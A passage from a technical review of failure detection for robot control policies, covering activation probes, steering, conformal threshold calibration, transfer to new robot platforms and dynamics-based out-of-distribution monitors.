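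Elapsed time may also have helped. The paper's definition suggests that "the first quarter" is measured against each rollout's own length. With a limit of 400 steps, it would cover 100 steps of a failed rollout but only 50 steps of one that succeeded and stopped after 200. A detector that receives the step number could use this difference. SAFE-MLP could benefit too, since its score grows with every step.

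Action measurements have a clear advantage when engineers change the policy. A probe trained on GR00T's activations can't be used on π0.5, because the two models have different units, but ActProbe can be trained on one and used on the other. After training on GR00T, it reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70 on π0.5, depending on the kind of task. That is better than guessing but mostly below the 0.70 to 0.74 it reached after training on π0.5. Both policies ran in the same simulator, so this test provides little evidence of how well ActProbe would work if the policy stayed the same and the robot changed. A new robot may change the actions too. If its arm needs commands 1.5 times as large, every plan grows by the same factor, and ActProbe could treat normal movements as large corrections.

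The OpenVLA experiment with the black rectangle also tested action disagreement, which is how much the model's actions vary across several slightly shifted copies of the same image. Its AUROC was only 0.496. This seems to contradict the case for using actions to detect failure, but it covers only one measure in one test, and other measures of the actions may still be useful. ActProbe measures how actions change over time, and on OpenVLA it reached 0.74 on unseen tasks. The two tests also had different targets, since one was for detecting the steps just before a failure and the other was for predicting whether the whole rollout would fail.

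### A probe on a different robot

ActProbe also reports a test close to the situation engineers face after a transfer. A GR00T policy trained in simulation, where it controlled a Franka arm, was run, without further training, on a real two-armed humanoid, the Unitree G1-D. The failure detectors and their thresholds also came from simulation. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one.

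| Task | ActProbe | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a pear | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Picking up a milk carton | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 trials, SAFE-MLP in 5, and STAC-Single, a version of STAC that needs less computation because it uses only one plan per decision, in 1. The researchers present these results as successful transfer because ActProbe was correct most often. However, every trial either failed or succeeded, so a detector that gave the same answer every time would have been correct in at least 12 trials if that answer matched the more common outcome.

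STAC-Single's result is too poor to be explained by guessing. It most likely gave almost the same answer in every trial and was nearly always wrong, for example by raising no alarm while the robot kept failing. The threshold from simulation may have been unsuitable for the real robot. If so, the scores could still contain useful information, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

### Does the failure signal cause the failure?

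A failure probe may detect only a consequence of failure, such as a cup lying on the table, in which case changing the activations it reads might not help the robot. Researchers can test this by altering those activations during a rollout, which is called steering, and checking whether the success rate changes.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, steered a frozen π0.5 model on 15 simulated tasks with new backgrounds or rearranged objects. For each task they collected up to 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts. They labelled a failed rollout as failing from the moment the robot's hand left the space it had moved through in successful rollouts. They then trained linear probes on the part of the model that generates actions, one for each layer and each position in the planned chunk of actions.

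A probe's weights form a vector w, which points in the direction of predicted failure. During a rollout, the method replaces an activation vector r with

r + sα(‖r‖/‖w‖)w,

where α sets the strength and s is +1 or −1. With α at 0.1, the vector moves by a tenth of its own length. The researchers did this in every layer at the last denoising step, at the position where the probe had the highest AUROC.

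| Steering | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| Random direction | 44.0% |
| Probe's direction, at the least predictive position in each layer | 52.7% |
| Probe's direction, at a random position in each layer | 57.3% |
| Probe's direction, at the most predictive position in each layer | 66.2% |

As with Saito and colleagues' mapper, the gain must have come from the altered activations. The random direction's result suggests that an arbitrary disturbance would not have helped. On two real tasks with changed backgrounds (removing a memory module from a motherboard and unplugging a USB connector), steering raised the total from 18 to 38 successes in 100 trials.

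The method sometimes raises success by steering the activations towards what the probe classifies as failure. The researchers chose the sign s for each task by trial. In 6 of the 15 simulated tasks they chose +1, which steers in this direction, and success rose in five of those six. Three of the four largest gains came from steering this way, including one from 19% to 73% on putting milk in a basket. The researchers also used +1 for both real tasks.

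*RoboIRS* suggests that each direction represents some property that the task needs in the right amount, and that the policy has too little of it in some tasks and too much in others. The paper also warns that a direction can predict failure without having any useful effect on behaviour. Engineers therefore can't tell from a high failure score which way to move the activations along a direction, so they have to try both ways. Testing five strengths with 20 rollouts each takes 100 rollouts per task, even if the first sign they try is the right one.

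A direction that works under one change may not work under another. The direction found for putting a bowl on a plate with a new background raised success from 62% to 86% when used with rearranged objects. In both cases the robot tended to grasp the bowl inaccurately. But a direction from one version of a task with a can of soup lowered success on another version from about 59% without steering to 46%. The robot had confused the soup with butter in the first version but with salad dressing in the second. A platform change that introduces a new kind of mistake could likewise make an existing direction useless or harmful.

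### What a failure probe may be reading

A probe's direction can combine many properties, some about the scene and some about the movement. One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. If the vector (3, 2) were three times a feature for "gripper closing" plus twice a feature for "red object in view", researchers could change the 3 without changing the 2.

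According to the *RoboIRS* paper, Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on VLAs in 2026 and found some features that represented movements recurring across tasks and others that reflected particular memorised episodes. Steering confirmed that selected features affected the robot's behaviour. The difference between the two kinds of feature could matter for failure probes, because a probe that relied on memorised episodes would do well on familiar tasks and badly elsewhere, much as SAFE-MLP did on the real arm. Nobody seems to have checked whether this explains SAFE-MLP's results.

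Probes can also detect something more specific than failure. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read movement direction and gripper state from π0.5's activations on LIBERO tasks. They compared several signals, including which parts of the image the model attended to, and the confidence of the movement-direction probe appeared to predict failure best. This signal comes from the activations but concerns the intended movement, so it may depend less on the scene than a general failure probe does. It summarises a whole rollout, so the result doesn't show how early the signal could warn of failure. One could test its robustness by moving the camera and checking whether the probe's confidence still fell mainly in the rollouts that failed.

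## Setting the alarm threshold on a new platform

A detector raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. A threshold that is too low stops the robot during successful rollouts, and one that is too high misses failures. SAFE, FIPER and FAIL-Detect set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to limit how often a new score will cross the threshold.

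### The rank of a new score

Engineers start with n successful rollouts that they did not use to fit the detector. They note the highest score in each one, because a single crossing at any step is enough to raise an alarm. They also choose α, the false alarm rate they are willing to accept. The threshold is then the k-th smallest of the n highest scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 29 and α = 0.1, k is 27.

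Suppose the policy completes a 30th successful rollout, and the 30 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new rollout's highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 30. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 28th, 29th or 30th, so the chance of a false alarm is 3/30, or 10%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result that the chance of a false alarm is at most α and, without ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores.

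The rule needs at least 9 rollouts for a false alarm rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%, because k can't exceed n. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 10 successful rollouts for each real task and averaged its results over planned rates from 1% to 10%. With 10 rollouts, the rule gives a threshold only for the 10% rate, so the lower rates had no guarantee.

Engineers can't get around this minimum by counting single steps instead of rollouts. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that steps are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it, so they calibrate on whole rollouts. A threshold that 10% of single steps exceed would also be much too low, because an average of 10 steps would exceed it in a successful rollout of 100 steps.

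### What the guarantee covers

The 10% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 29 rollouts that engineers might have collected. If the rollouts are independent, nine out of ten thresholds set from 29 rollouts have a false alarm rate between about 3% and 20%. With 299 rollouts, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. The rate is also an average over tasks, so a detector could raise no false alarms when the robot picks up cups and raise them on 20% of successful rollouts when it folds towels.

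The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it but catch only about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues note that a similar guarantee for catching failures would require examples of failure.

The guarantee also depends on how engineers combine signals. If an alarm requires two signals at once, as in FIPER, the false alarm rate can't exceed α, because every false alarm is also a false alarm for each signal alone. If either signal is enough to raise an alarm, the two rates can add up, so engineers who want at most 10% overall can calibrate each signal for 5%.

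### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Some scores change systematically over a rollout. SAFE-MLP's score, for example, is a running sum, so it can only rise. A constant threshold has to be above the score a normal rollout reaches by the end, which makes it too high to catch most problems near the beginning.

A functional conformal band solves this by giving each step its own threshold while still limiting false alarms over the whole rollout. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for curves in general. To build such a band, engineers divide the successful rollouts into two groups. From the first group, they calculate the average score μ(t) at each step t, along with a scale s(t), such as the usual spread of the scores at that step. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest distance from the average, measured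 in units of s(t). This gives one number per rollout, so they can apply the rank rule to get a multiplier m. The threshold is then

μ(t) + m s(t).

Suppose the score averages 5 at step 50 and 10 at step 100, with spreads of 1 and 2. If m is 2, the thresholds are 7 and 14. A rollout that scores 9 at step 50 raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 14.

*SAFE* fits its band to successful rollouts of tasks that the probe trained on, then applies the band to unseen tasks. In three of five settings, a larger share of successful rollouts crossed the band than planned. The robot was the same, so a change of task alone can break the band's guarantee.

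Römer and colleagues compared a constant threshold and a band against a simpler method that sets the threshold separately at each step. The table gives averages over FIPER's five tasks, with detection time as a share of the time limit.

| Threshold | False alarms on successes | Failures detected | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Band | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate for each step | 35% | 91% | 30% |

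The planned false alarm rate averaged 5.5%, and all three methods exceeded it. The third method doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate for a whole rollout, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. The first two do, but only for rollouts like those in the calibration set, and many test rollouts had changed objects or starting positions. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated FIPER on the same rollouts. Detectors tend to give lower scores to rollouts they were trained on, which makes the threshold too low for new ones.

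### How a new platform breaks the guarantee

The rank argument fails if successful rollouts on the new platform tend to score higher or lower than those on the old one. In this invented example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and 10% of successful rollouts on the old platform exceed the threshold of 12.56. The new platform either raises every score by 5.1 or lowers every score by 5.1.

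| | Old robot | New robot, higher scores | New robot, lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of successes | 10 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| Average score of failures | 14 | 19.1 | 8.9 |
| False alarms on successes | 10% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| Failures detected | 76% | over 99% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an engineer who checked only AUROC on the new robot would miss the problem in both cases. In the last column, the detector stays within its limit of 10% false alarms but misses nearly every failure. Scores could realistically fall on a new platform, since unfamiliar inputs can shrink activations.

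Seo and colleagues measured the effect of a misplaced threshold in a simulated driving task. Their system overrides commands that could lead to danger or to a situation where its predictions are unreliable. With the calibrated threshold, it detected 95% of dangerous states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it accepted from 93% to 85%.

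A band can fail on a new arm even if the scores are no higher than on the old arm. Suppose the score always rises while the gripper closes, which happened around step 40 on the old arm, so the band is high around step 40 and lower afterwards. If a slower arm closes its gripper around step 80, the same normal rise crosses the band. If it also needs more steps than any calibration rollout had, the band has no threshold for the extra steps.

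Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the damage. Adapted to alarms, their result is

extra false alarm rate ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration rollout i (1 in the ordinary method). The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the full list of scores changes if rollout i and the new rollout swap places. For independent rollouts, dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ², where δ is the largest difference between the two platforms in the probability that a score falls in any one range.

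If δ is 0.05, the limit with 29 old rollouts is 9 percentage points, so a planned rate of 10% could rise to at most about 19%. In the example above, δ is 0.8, because 10% of successes exceed 12.56 on the old robot and 90% do on the new one. The limit is then 93 points, so the rate could be anything up to 100%. The guarantee weakens gradually under a small shift, but engineers can't calculate the limit for a new robot without knowing how its scores differ from the old robot's.

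Only differences in the scores affect δ. If a new tablecloth changes the images but not the detector's scores, δ is 0 and the guarantee still holds.

### Recalibrating, weighting and re-centring

Engineers can adjust the threshold in several ways, which differ in their assumptions and in how much data they need from the new platform.

| Method | Assumption | Data from the new platform, for a planned rate of 10% |
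|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating | Later successes resemble the new calibration rollouts | At least 9 successful rollouts, preferably 29 or more |
| Weighting by likelihood ratio | The old platform covered every new situation, and each situation leads to the same scores and chance of success on both | Enough observations to estimate how common each situation is |
| Fixed weights | The shift is small | None, but a few successful rollouts help |
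| Re-centring | Every score changes by the same amount | A few successful rollouts, without a guarantee |

Recalibrating makes the weakest assumption. Engineers discard the old scores and apply the rank rule to successful rollouts from the new platform. In the example with higher scores, the threshold would rise to about 17.7, and the detector would work as well as before. To collect 29 successes, engineers need about 58 attempts if half succeed and 145 if a fifth do, and someone has to watch every attempt because the alarm isn't yet reliable. Recalibration also can't help if failures no longer score higher than successes, because the detector would then be useless for detecting failures even at the planned false alarm rate.

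Tibshirani and colleagues instead reuse the old data. They weight each old example by its likelihood ratio, which is how common its situation is on the new platform divided by how common it was on the old one. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new example, whose score the method treats as infinite.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of test conditions, the intervals did so only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. The data had only five input variables, so the ratios were much easier to estimate than they would be for camera images.

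Weighting reduces the amount of useful data. Suppose 5 of 29 calibration rollouts involved glass cups and 24 involved plastic ones, and the robot moves to a kitchen where 90% of the cups are glass. Each rollout with glass gets a weight of 5.2 and each one with plastic gets 0.12. A common formula for the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

gives about 6 rollouts. When the robot picks up a glass cup, the new rollout has 15% of the total weight. The old scores can then never account for 90% of it, so there is no finite threshold for a planned rate of 10%.

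A new robot body can make this problem extreme. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that distinguishes old data from new, which here would be a domain probe. If it gives probability p to the new platform, the weight is p/(1 − p). One type of classifier they used sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so they kept p between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. With the same limits, a near-perfect domain probe, like those Wei, Lei and their colleagues trained on simulated and real activations, would give p = 0.01 to every old rollout and p = 0.99 to the new one. The weights would be about 0.01 and 99, so the threshold would again be infinite and the alarm would never sound.

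Even with perfect overlap, weighting wouldn't be enough if the motors differed. It corrects for how often the robot meets each situation, but a weaker motor changes what happens in the same situation. The drone with the water bottle is an example.

Engineers who have a few successful rollouts from the new platform can combine them with the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) gives each new example a weight of 1 and each old one its likelihood ratio. The method of Barber and colleagues doesn't require that ratio, but engineers must fix the weights before looking at the data. If they give 5 new rollouts a weight of 1 and 29 old ones a weight of 0.2, for example, the limit on extra false alarms at a δ of 0.05 falls from 9 to about 5 percentage points. At a δ of 0.8 the limit is still 47 points, so adding a few new rollouts can't make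 up for using old data from a very different robot. If the platforms turn out not to differ, the Barber method keeps its full guarantee, whereas weighting with estimated likelihood ratios has none.

Barber and colleagues also mention a method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the threshold during use by comparing the error rate so far with the target rate. For a robot, this would require knowing whether each rollout that raised an alarm would otherwise have succeeded. If the alarm stops the robot, engineers can't find that out.

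### When re-centring hides a fault

Re-centring subtracts the change in the average score between platforms and keeps the old threshold. In the example with higher scores, subtracting 5.1 would fully solve the problem. Re-centring needs little data, but a small sample gives an imprecise average. With 5 successful rollouts, the standard error of the average is 0.9, so the false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

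Calculating the new average from all rollouts avoids having to judge which ones succeeded, but it can make the detector miss failures. Suppose both robots have the same score distributions, with an average of 10 for successes and 14 for failures, but a delay in the new robot's motors makes the policy fail 80% of the time. The average over all rollouts on the new robot is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2, which is 3.2 higher than the average for successes on the old robot. Subtracting this difference from the new scores lowers the average for failures to 10.8, and the detector catches only 19% of them instead of 76%. This happens because the difference came from the fault, not from a harmless property of the robot. Refitting the average activations in a Mahalanobis detector on the same rollouts would carry the same risk.

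Using only successful rollouts reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because some successful rollouts should also trigger an alarm. If a loose joint makes the new arm shake in every rollout, including successful ones, both re-centring and recalibration will make shaking look normal. Engineers should therefore watch the rollouts they use for calibration and leave out any in which the robot behaves unacceptably.

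### Detection delay

A correct alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Raising the threshold or requiring several high scores in a row usually reduces false alarms but also delays correct ones.

Suppose each decision in a successful rollout independently has a 2% chance of a high score. Over 50 decisions, the chance of at least one high score is 64%, but the chance of two in a row is only about 2%. Requiring two in a row before raising an alarm therefore reduces false alarms, though usually by less in practice, because one high score makes another more likely. For example, the OpenVLA monitor from the black-rectangle experiment still gave frequent warnings under this rule.

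The delay depends on how often the policy computes. If there is a new score every 0.8 seconds, requiring three high scores instead of one delays the alarm by at least 1.6 seconds. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 32 centimetres in that time.

Engineers should calibrate the threshold for the alarm rule they will use. If the alarm sounds only when two scores in a row exceed the threshold, they can take the lower score of each neighbouring pair and record the highest of these values for each rollout. For a rollout with scores of 3, 9, 4, 6, 7 and 5, the recorded value is 6, while the highest single score is 9. Applying the rank rule to the recorded values keeps the guarantee, and the lower threshold makes the alarm more sensitive to a persistent rise.

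Seo and colleagues allow a fixed share of the steps in a rollout to have high scores, whether or not those steps are consecutive. With a share of 5%, they would ignore the five highest scores in a rollout of 100 steps and calibrate on the sixth highest. The guarantee limits how many normal rollouts have more than five steps above the threshold. Sounding the alarm at the first step above the threshold could cause false alarms in far more of them.

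Scores can also be added up over time. Römer and colleagues found that summing all scores since the start could improve accuracy but raised alarms much later, mostly because failed rollouts last longer and so reach a higher total. Summing only the scores from recent steps gave earlier warnings.

Published detection times are not always comparable. *SAFE* averages over all failed rollouts and counts a missed failure as detected at the end of the rollout, whereas Römer and colleagues average only over the failures they detected. If a detector caught half of all failures, each a fifth of the way through the rollout, its average detection time would be 0.6 by the first method and 0.2 by the second. Römer and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives less credit to later alarms. An alarm 30% of the way through a failed rollout counts as 0.7 of a correct detection, and a missed failure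 counts as 0.

An alarm raised early in a run may still come too late to prevent the failure. *SAFE* therefore compares alarm times with the times at which people said they would have taken over. With α at 0.15, SAFE-MLP often raised the alarm before people would have taken over on π0 and π0-FAST. On a faster robot, the same number of steps might leave less time to intervene, so engineers would need to measure the delay again.

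## Platform changes that the activations do not show

An activation monitor can't detect a change of platform if the new robot produces the same observations as the old one, or if the network maps different observations to the same activations. A better threshold doesn't help in either case, because the monitor's score doesn't change.

### The same observation on two robots

Suppose a robot arm swings sideways about its base, and a camera on the wrist shows a cup 5 centimetres to the left of the gripper. The policy has no memory and receives only this image and the joint angle. It learned the task on a 50-centimetre arm, where a turn of 0.1 radians moves the gripper 5 centimetres. On a 60-centimetre arm, the image and the angle are the same, so every activation is the same and the policy again commands 0.1 radians. The gripper moves 6 centimetres and stops 1 centimetre past the cup.

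The next image, with the cup 1 centimetre to the right, is also ordinary. The policy turns the arm back by 0.02 radians, which moves the gripper 1.2 centimetres and leaves an error of 0.2 centimetres. The gripper reaches the cup without any unusual activations in the policy. On an arm 110 centimetres long, the same policy would overshoot further each time, by 6, 7.2 and then 8.6 centimetres. Its activations would become unfamiliar only once the errors were larger than any in training.

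No single observation shows what has changed, as with the water bottle on the hovering drone. A policy that receives past observations and commands can infer the change, as the *RAPTOR* policy does. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes another policy that estimates hidden properties, such as mass and torque limits, from a short window of past observations and actions.

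Two real arms, the Piper and the Piper-X, resemble this example. They have the same sensors, and their images and joint readings have the same dimensions, but their kinematics differ. In *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on the Piper-X with five tasks demonstrated only on the Piper. π0 and π0.5 received no direct information about which arm they controlled, while HoloBrain-0.5 received a description of the robot's links and joints and the positions of its cameras. The table shows progress scores on the Piper-X.

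| Task | π0 | π0.5 | HoloBrain-0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object into bag | 9.4% | 1.9% | 38.1% |
| Object into drawer | 72.0% | 47.0% | 91.0% |
| Closing a laptop | 26.7% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Objects into basket | 2.0% | 2.5% | 91.5% |
| Phone onto stand | 28.1% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Average | 27.6% | 17.4% | 63.3% |

HoloBrain-0.5 had trained on other tasks with the Piper-X, so only the combination of task and robot was new. Part of its lead may also come from its different architecture and its pretraining, which included 1,653 hours of data from these two kinds of arm, rather than from the robot's description.

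HoloBrain-0.5 was also the better model to begin with. In another of the report's tests, presumably on the Piper, π0 averaged 69%, π0.5 68% and HoloBrain-0.5 79% on four tasks with nearly the same names. On the Piper-X, the averages for those four tasks were 34%, 21% and 56%. HoloBrain-0.5 therefore lost the least, about 23 points compared with 35 for π0 and 47 for π0.5, but the description didn't make the two arms equivalent. The drop also varied by task. π0 did about as well with the drawer in both tests, but its score with the bag fell from 84% to 9%.

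Lin and colleagues did not measure activations. π0's activations may well have differed between the arms, because inputs with the same dimensions can have different values, and a camera that saw the whole arm might show how the arms differ. HoloBrain-0.5 takes a description of the arm as an input, so its activations should differ between the arms even when the images match. That difference would disappear if an engineer loaded the Piper's description on a Piper-X by mistake.

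Changes that a camera can't show can greatly lower a policy's success rate. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated tests with a two-armed robot in which changes to appearance and layout lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. Changing the physics, along with the table's geometry and the camera's position, lowered π0.5's success from 76.8% to 31.6%. In the paper's own simulations, five frozen policies averaged 27.8% success under eleven physical changes. In one case, a hidden load of 35 newtons, the weight of about 3.6 kilograms, made the arm drop a box short of its basket.

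### Different observations, the same activations

An activation monitor can also miss a change that the sensors record. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. They trained a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, where a point from an empty part of the plane coincided with the training data, so no distance measured between these features could show that the point was unfamiliar.

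In their models, the training objective itself encouraged collapse. It contains a penalty,

log |K + σ²I|,

where K lists how similar the features of each pair of training examples are, σ² is the noise in the data, and the bars denote a determinant. For two examples with similarity k, and ignoring the noise, the determinant is 1 − k². This is 0.75 when k is 0.5 but only 0.02 when k is 0.99, so training can lower the penalty by moving features closer together.

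Robot policies usually have other objectives, but collapse seems possible with those too. If every training robot had the same gripper, training would not force the encoder to represent finger length. A robot with longer fingers might then produce nearly the same activations, even though it needs to stop earlier.

van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent collapse by requiring the feature extractor f to roughly preserve distances:

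c‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C‖x − x′‖, with c > 0.

The lower limit stops different inputs from merging into the same features, and the upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. Both limits come from using layers that add a correction to their input and restricting how much that correction can stretch distances. For example, if the correction changes by at most half as much as the input, the layer's output changes by between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much as the input.

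They then trained two kinds of model to classify photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether they could use the models' uncertainty to tell these photographs from pictures of house numbers.

| Model | Accuracy, unconstrained | AUROC, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | AUROC, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 93.6% | 0.498 | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 93.7% | 0.876 | 95.6% | 0.958 |

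The unconstrained SV-DKL model was an accurate classifier, but its uncertainty was no better than guessing at identifying house numbers as unfamiliar. Good results on familiar data therefore don't show that a network's features can reveal unfamiliar data. The constrained models did better, but they also used a different architecture, which may account for some of the improvement.

Engineers can't add this constraint to a frozen policy, because it applies during training. They can still check for collapse by editing recorded images, for example to lengthen the gripper's fingers, and measuring how much the activations change.

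A similar loss of information can affect a model that predicts how a command will change a latent vector (a compressed description of the scene). Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, trained one on images of a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. The data contained no collisions, so close to the obstacle they showed only a narrow range of safe steering. The model predicted the results of those commands well but underestimated how much a different command would change the outcome. Its prediction for a turn towards the obstacle could therefore look like safe driving.

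The researchers gradually altered the steering and calculated three OOD scores:

- The average distance to the nearest training examples stayed below the alarm threshold however much the steering changed.
- The disagreement between several models sometimes fell as the steering became more unusual, because the models shared the same error.
- A score that, like logpZO, moves vectors towards random noise responded best but still accepted some dangerous commands.

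Yu and colleagues also derived a condition under which a detector must miss the error. Suppose that changing the command by d changes the true next vector by at least md, but the predicted one by at most Ld, where L is smaller than m. The prediction error is then at least

(m − L)d − ε₀,

where ε₀ is the error for the original command. If m is 1, L is 0.2 and ε₀ is 0.1, the error exceeds 0.3 for any d above 0.5. Suppose also that the OOD score starts 0.2 below the threshold and rises no faster than the predicted vector moves. It then can't cross the threshold until d exceeds 1, so every change between 0.5 and 1 causes a large error and no alarm.

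Adding a penalty for responding too weakly to commands improved detection in simulation and on a real robot, but the penalty can't make every prediction accurate. The failures happened because the detectors compared the predicted result with the training data. Comparing the prediction with the actual result would have exposed the error, but only after the vehicle had turned.

### Comparing predicted with observed movement

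A movement monitor predicts what a command would do on the old platform and measures how far the actual result differs. For the 60-centimetre arm, it would predict a movement of 5 centimetres and observe 6. If its errors on the old arm had a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres, the first movement would already be five standard deviations from the prediction, while the activations were still ordinary. The monitor would have to measure the gripper's position, because the joint angle would change by 0.1 radians on both arms.

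*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early benchmark for such monitors. Danesh and Fern ran trained policies in seven simulated environments, and at a random moment they either corrupted some sensor readings or changed the physics, for example by adding wind or altering the motors' power. Their monitors predicted each observation from earlier ones. The AUROC, averaged over the environments and four monitors, was 0.94 for sensor faults and 0.80 for physical changes. The physical changes were harder to detect, yet they reduced the policies' average reward more than the sensor faults did in all seven environments. The monitors also raised false alarms at roughly one in ten normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use.

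Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, tested a monitor on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They recorded the robot walking in circles on flat ground for 10 minutes and fitted a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range of likely predictions, to the recording. The model predicts the robot's position and heading from its current ones and the commanded forward and turning speeds. At each step, the monitor simulates 20 possible paths for the next 3 seconds and calculates their average squared distance from the path the robot then takes.

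| Condition | Steps flagged, their model | Steps flagged, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| A rope pulling on the body | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocky ground | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| A person poking the robot with a pole | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The disturbances affected only part of each walk (the rope, for example, was sometimes slack), so the shares of steps flagged under the last three conditions are not detection rates. The 1.8% for normal walking may be too low, since Marco and colleagues describe it as a result on the model's training data. They also rescaled the scores afterwards using all four conditions, which an engineer couldn't do during a walk. The robot's body stayed the same, but a pull from a rope affects its movement much as a weaker leg might.

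*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine changes to LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a policy lands by firing one of three engines or none. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and introduced each change a third of the way through 20 other flights. The detectors used the lander's state and movements, not the policy's activations. But this policy has no memory, so a change that leaves the observed states looking ordinary also leaves the activations looking ordinary.

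The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each change. The delay is the number of steps before that detector raised an alarm, and a delay of 334 means it never did.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some readings drop to zero | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
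| Readings shifted and more variable | State density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Movement prediction | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command stuck | State density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | Movement prediction | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Movement prediction | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Movement prediction | 0.869 | 326 |

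The movement monitor, which predicts the next state from the current state and command, was the best detector for all three changes that enlarged the lander's movements. Its AUROC fell as the change got smaller, from 0.93 when the movements were 2.2 times their normal size to 0.71 at 1.3 times and 0.61 at 1.15 times. The robot arm in the earlier example moves 1.2 times as far as it should, so a monitor with this much error might barely detect it.

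The delays are long partly because Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest error on held-out normal data. For the enlarged movements, the rolling statistics had a slightly lower AUROC (0.90) but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

With the stuck engine, the lander soon reached unusual positions and speeds, so a detector that measured only the rarity of each state did better than the movement monitor. An activation monitor might also detect such a fault, but only after the lander had strayed.

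Delayed readings are harder to interpret. Each one is a real earlier state, so it looks ordinary on its own. But the researchers added the delay to recordings of finished flights, so the policy never reacted to it. In a live flight, late readings could make the lander wobble, as they did with some of the *RAPTOR* drones, and the wobble might be easier to detect.

To calculate these AUROCs, the researchers compared each changed flight with a normal one at the same steps. Otherwise, a detector whose scores rise towards the end of every flight can appear to detect the change. One such detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared scores before and after the change, but only 0.54 when they compared changed and normal flights at the same steps.

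The movement itself can also help identify what has changed. Zhang and colleagues train a model on the original robot to work backwards from a movement to the command that would have caused it there. If the policy commanded 4 centimetres and the model infers a command of 2, the new robot is responding half as strongly. For each direction of movement, the method considers three explanations:

- Nothing has changed.
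- The robot scales every command and adds a constant offset.
- The response depends on the robot's state, as when a heavy object adds a load once the gripper has lifted it.

The method gives more weight to explanations that predict new movements well, then adjusts the commands to produce the movement the policy planned. In simulation, its estimate of the scale came close to the true value within four to six action chunks. The average success rate under the eleven physical changes rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, without changing the policies' weights.

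### What each kind of monitor can miss

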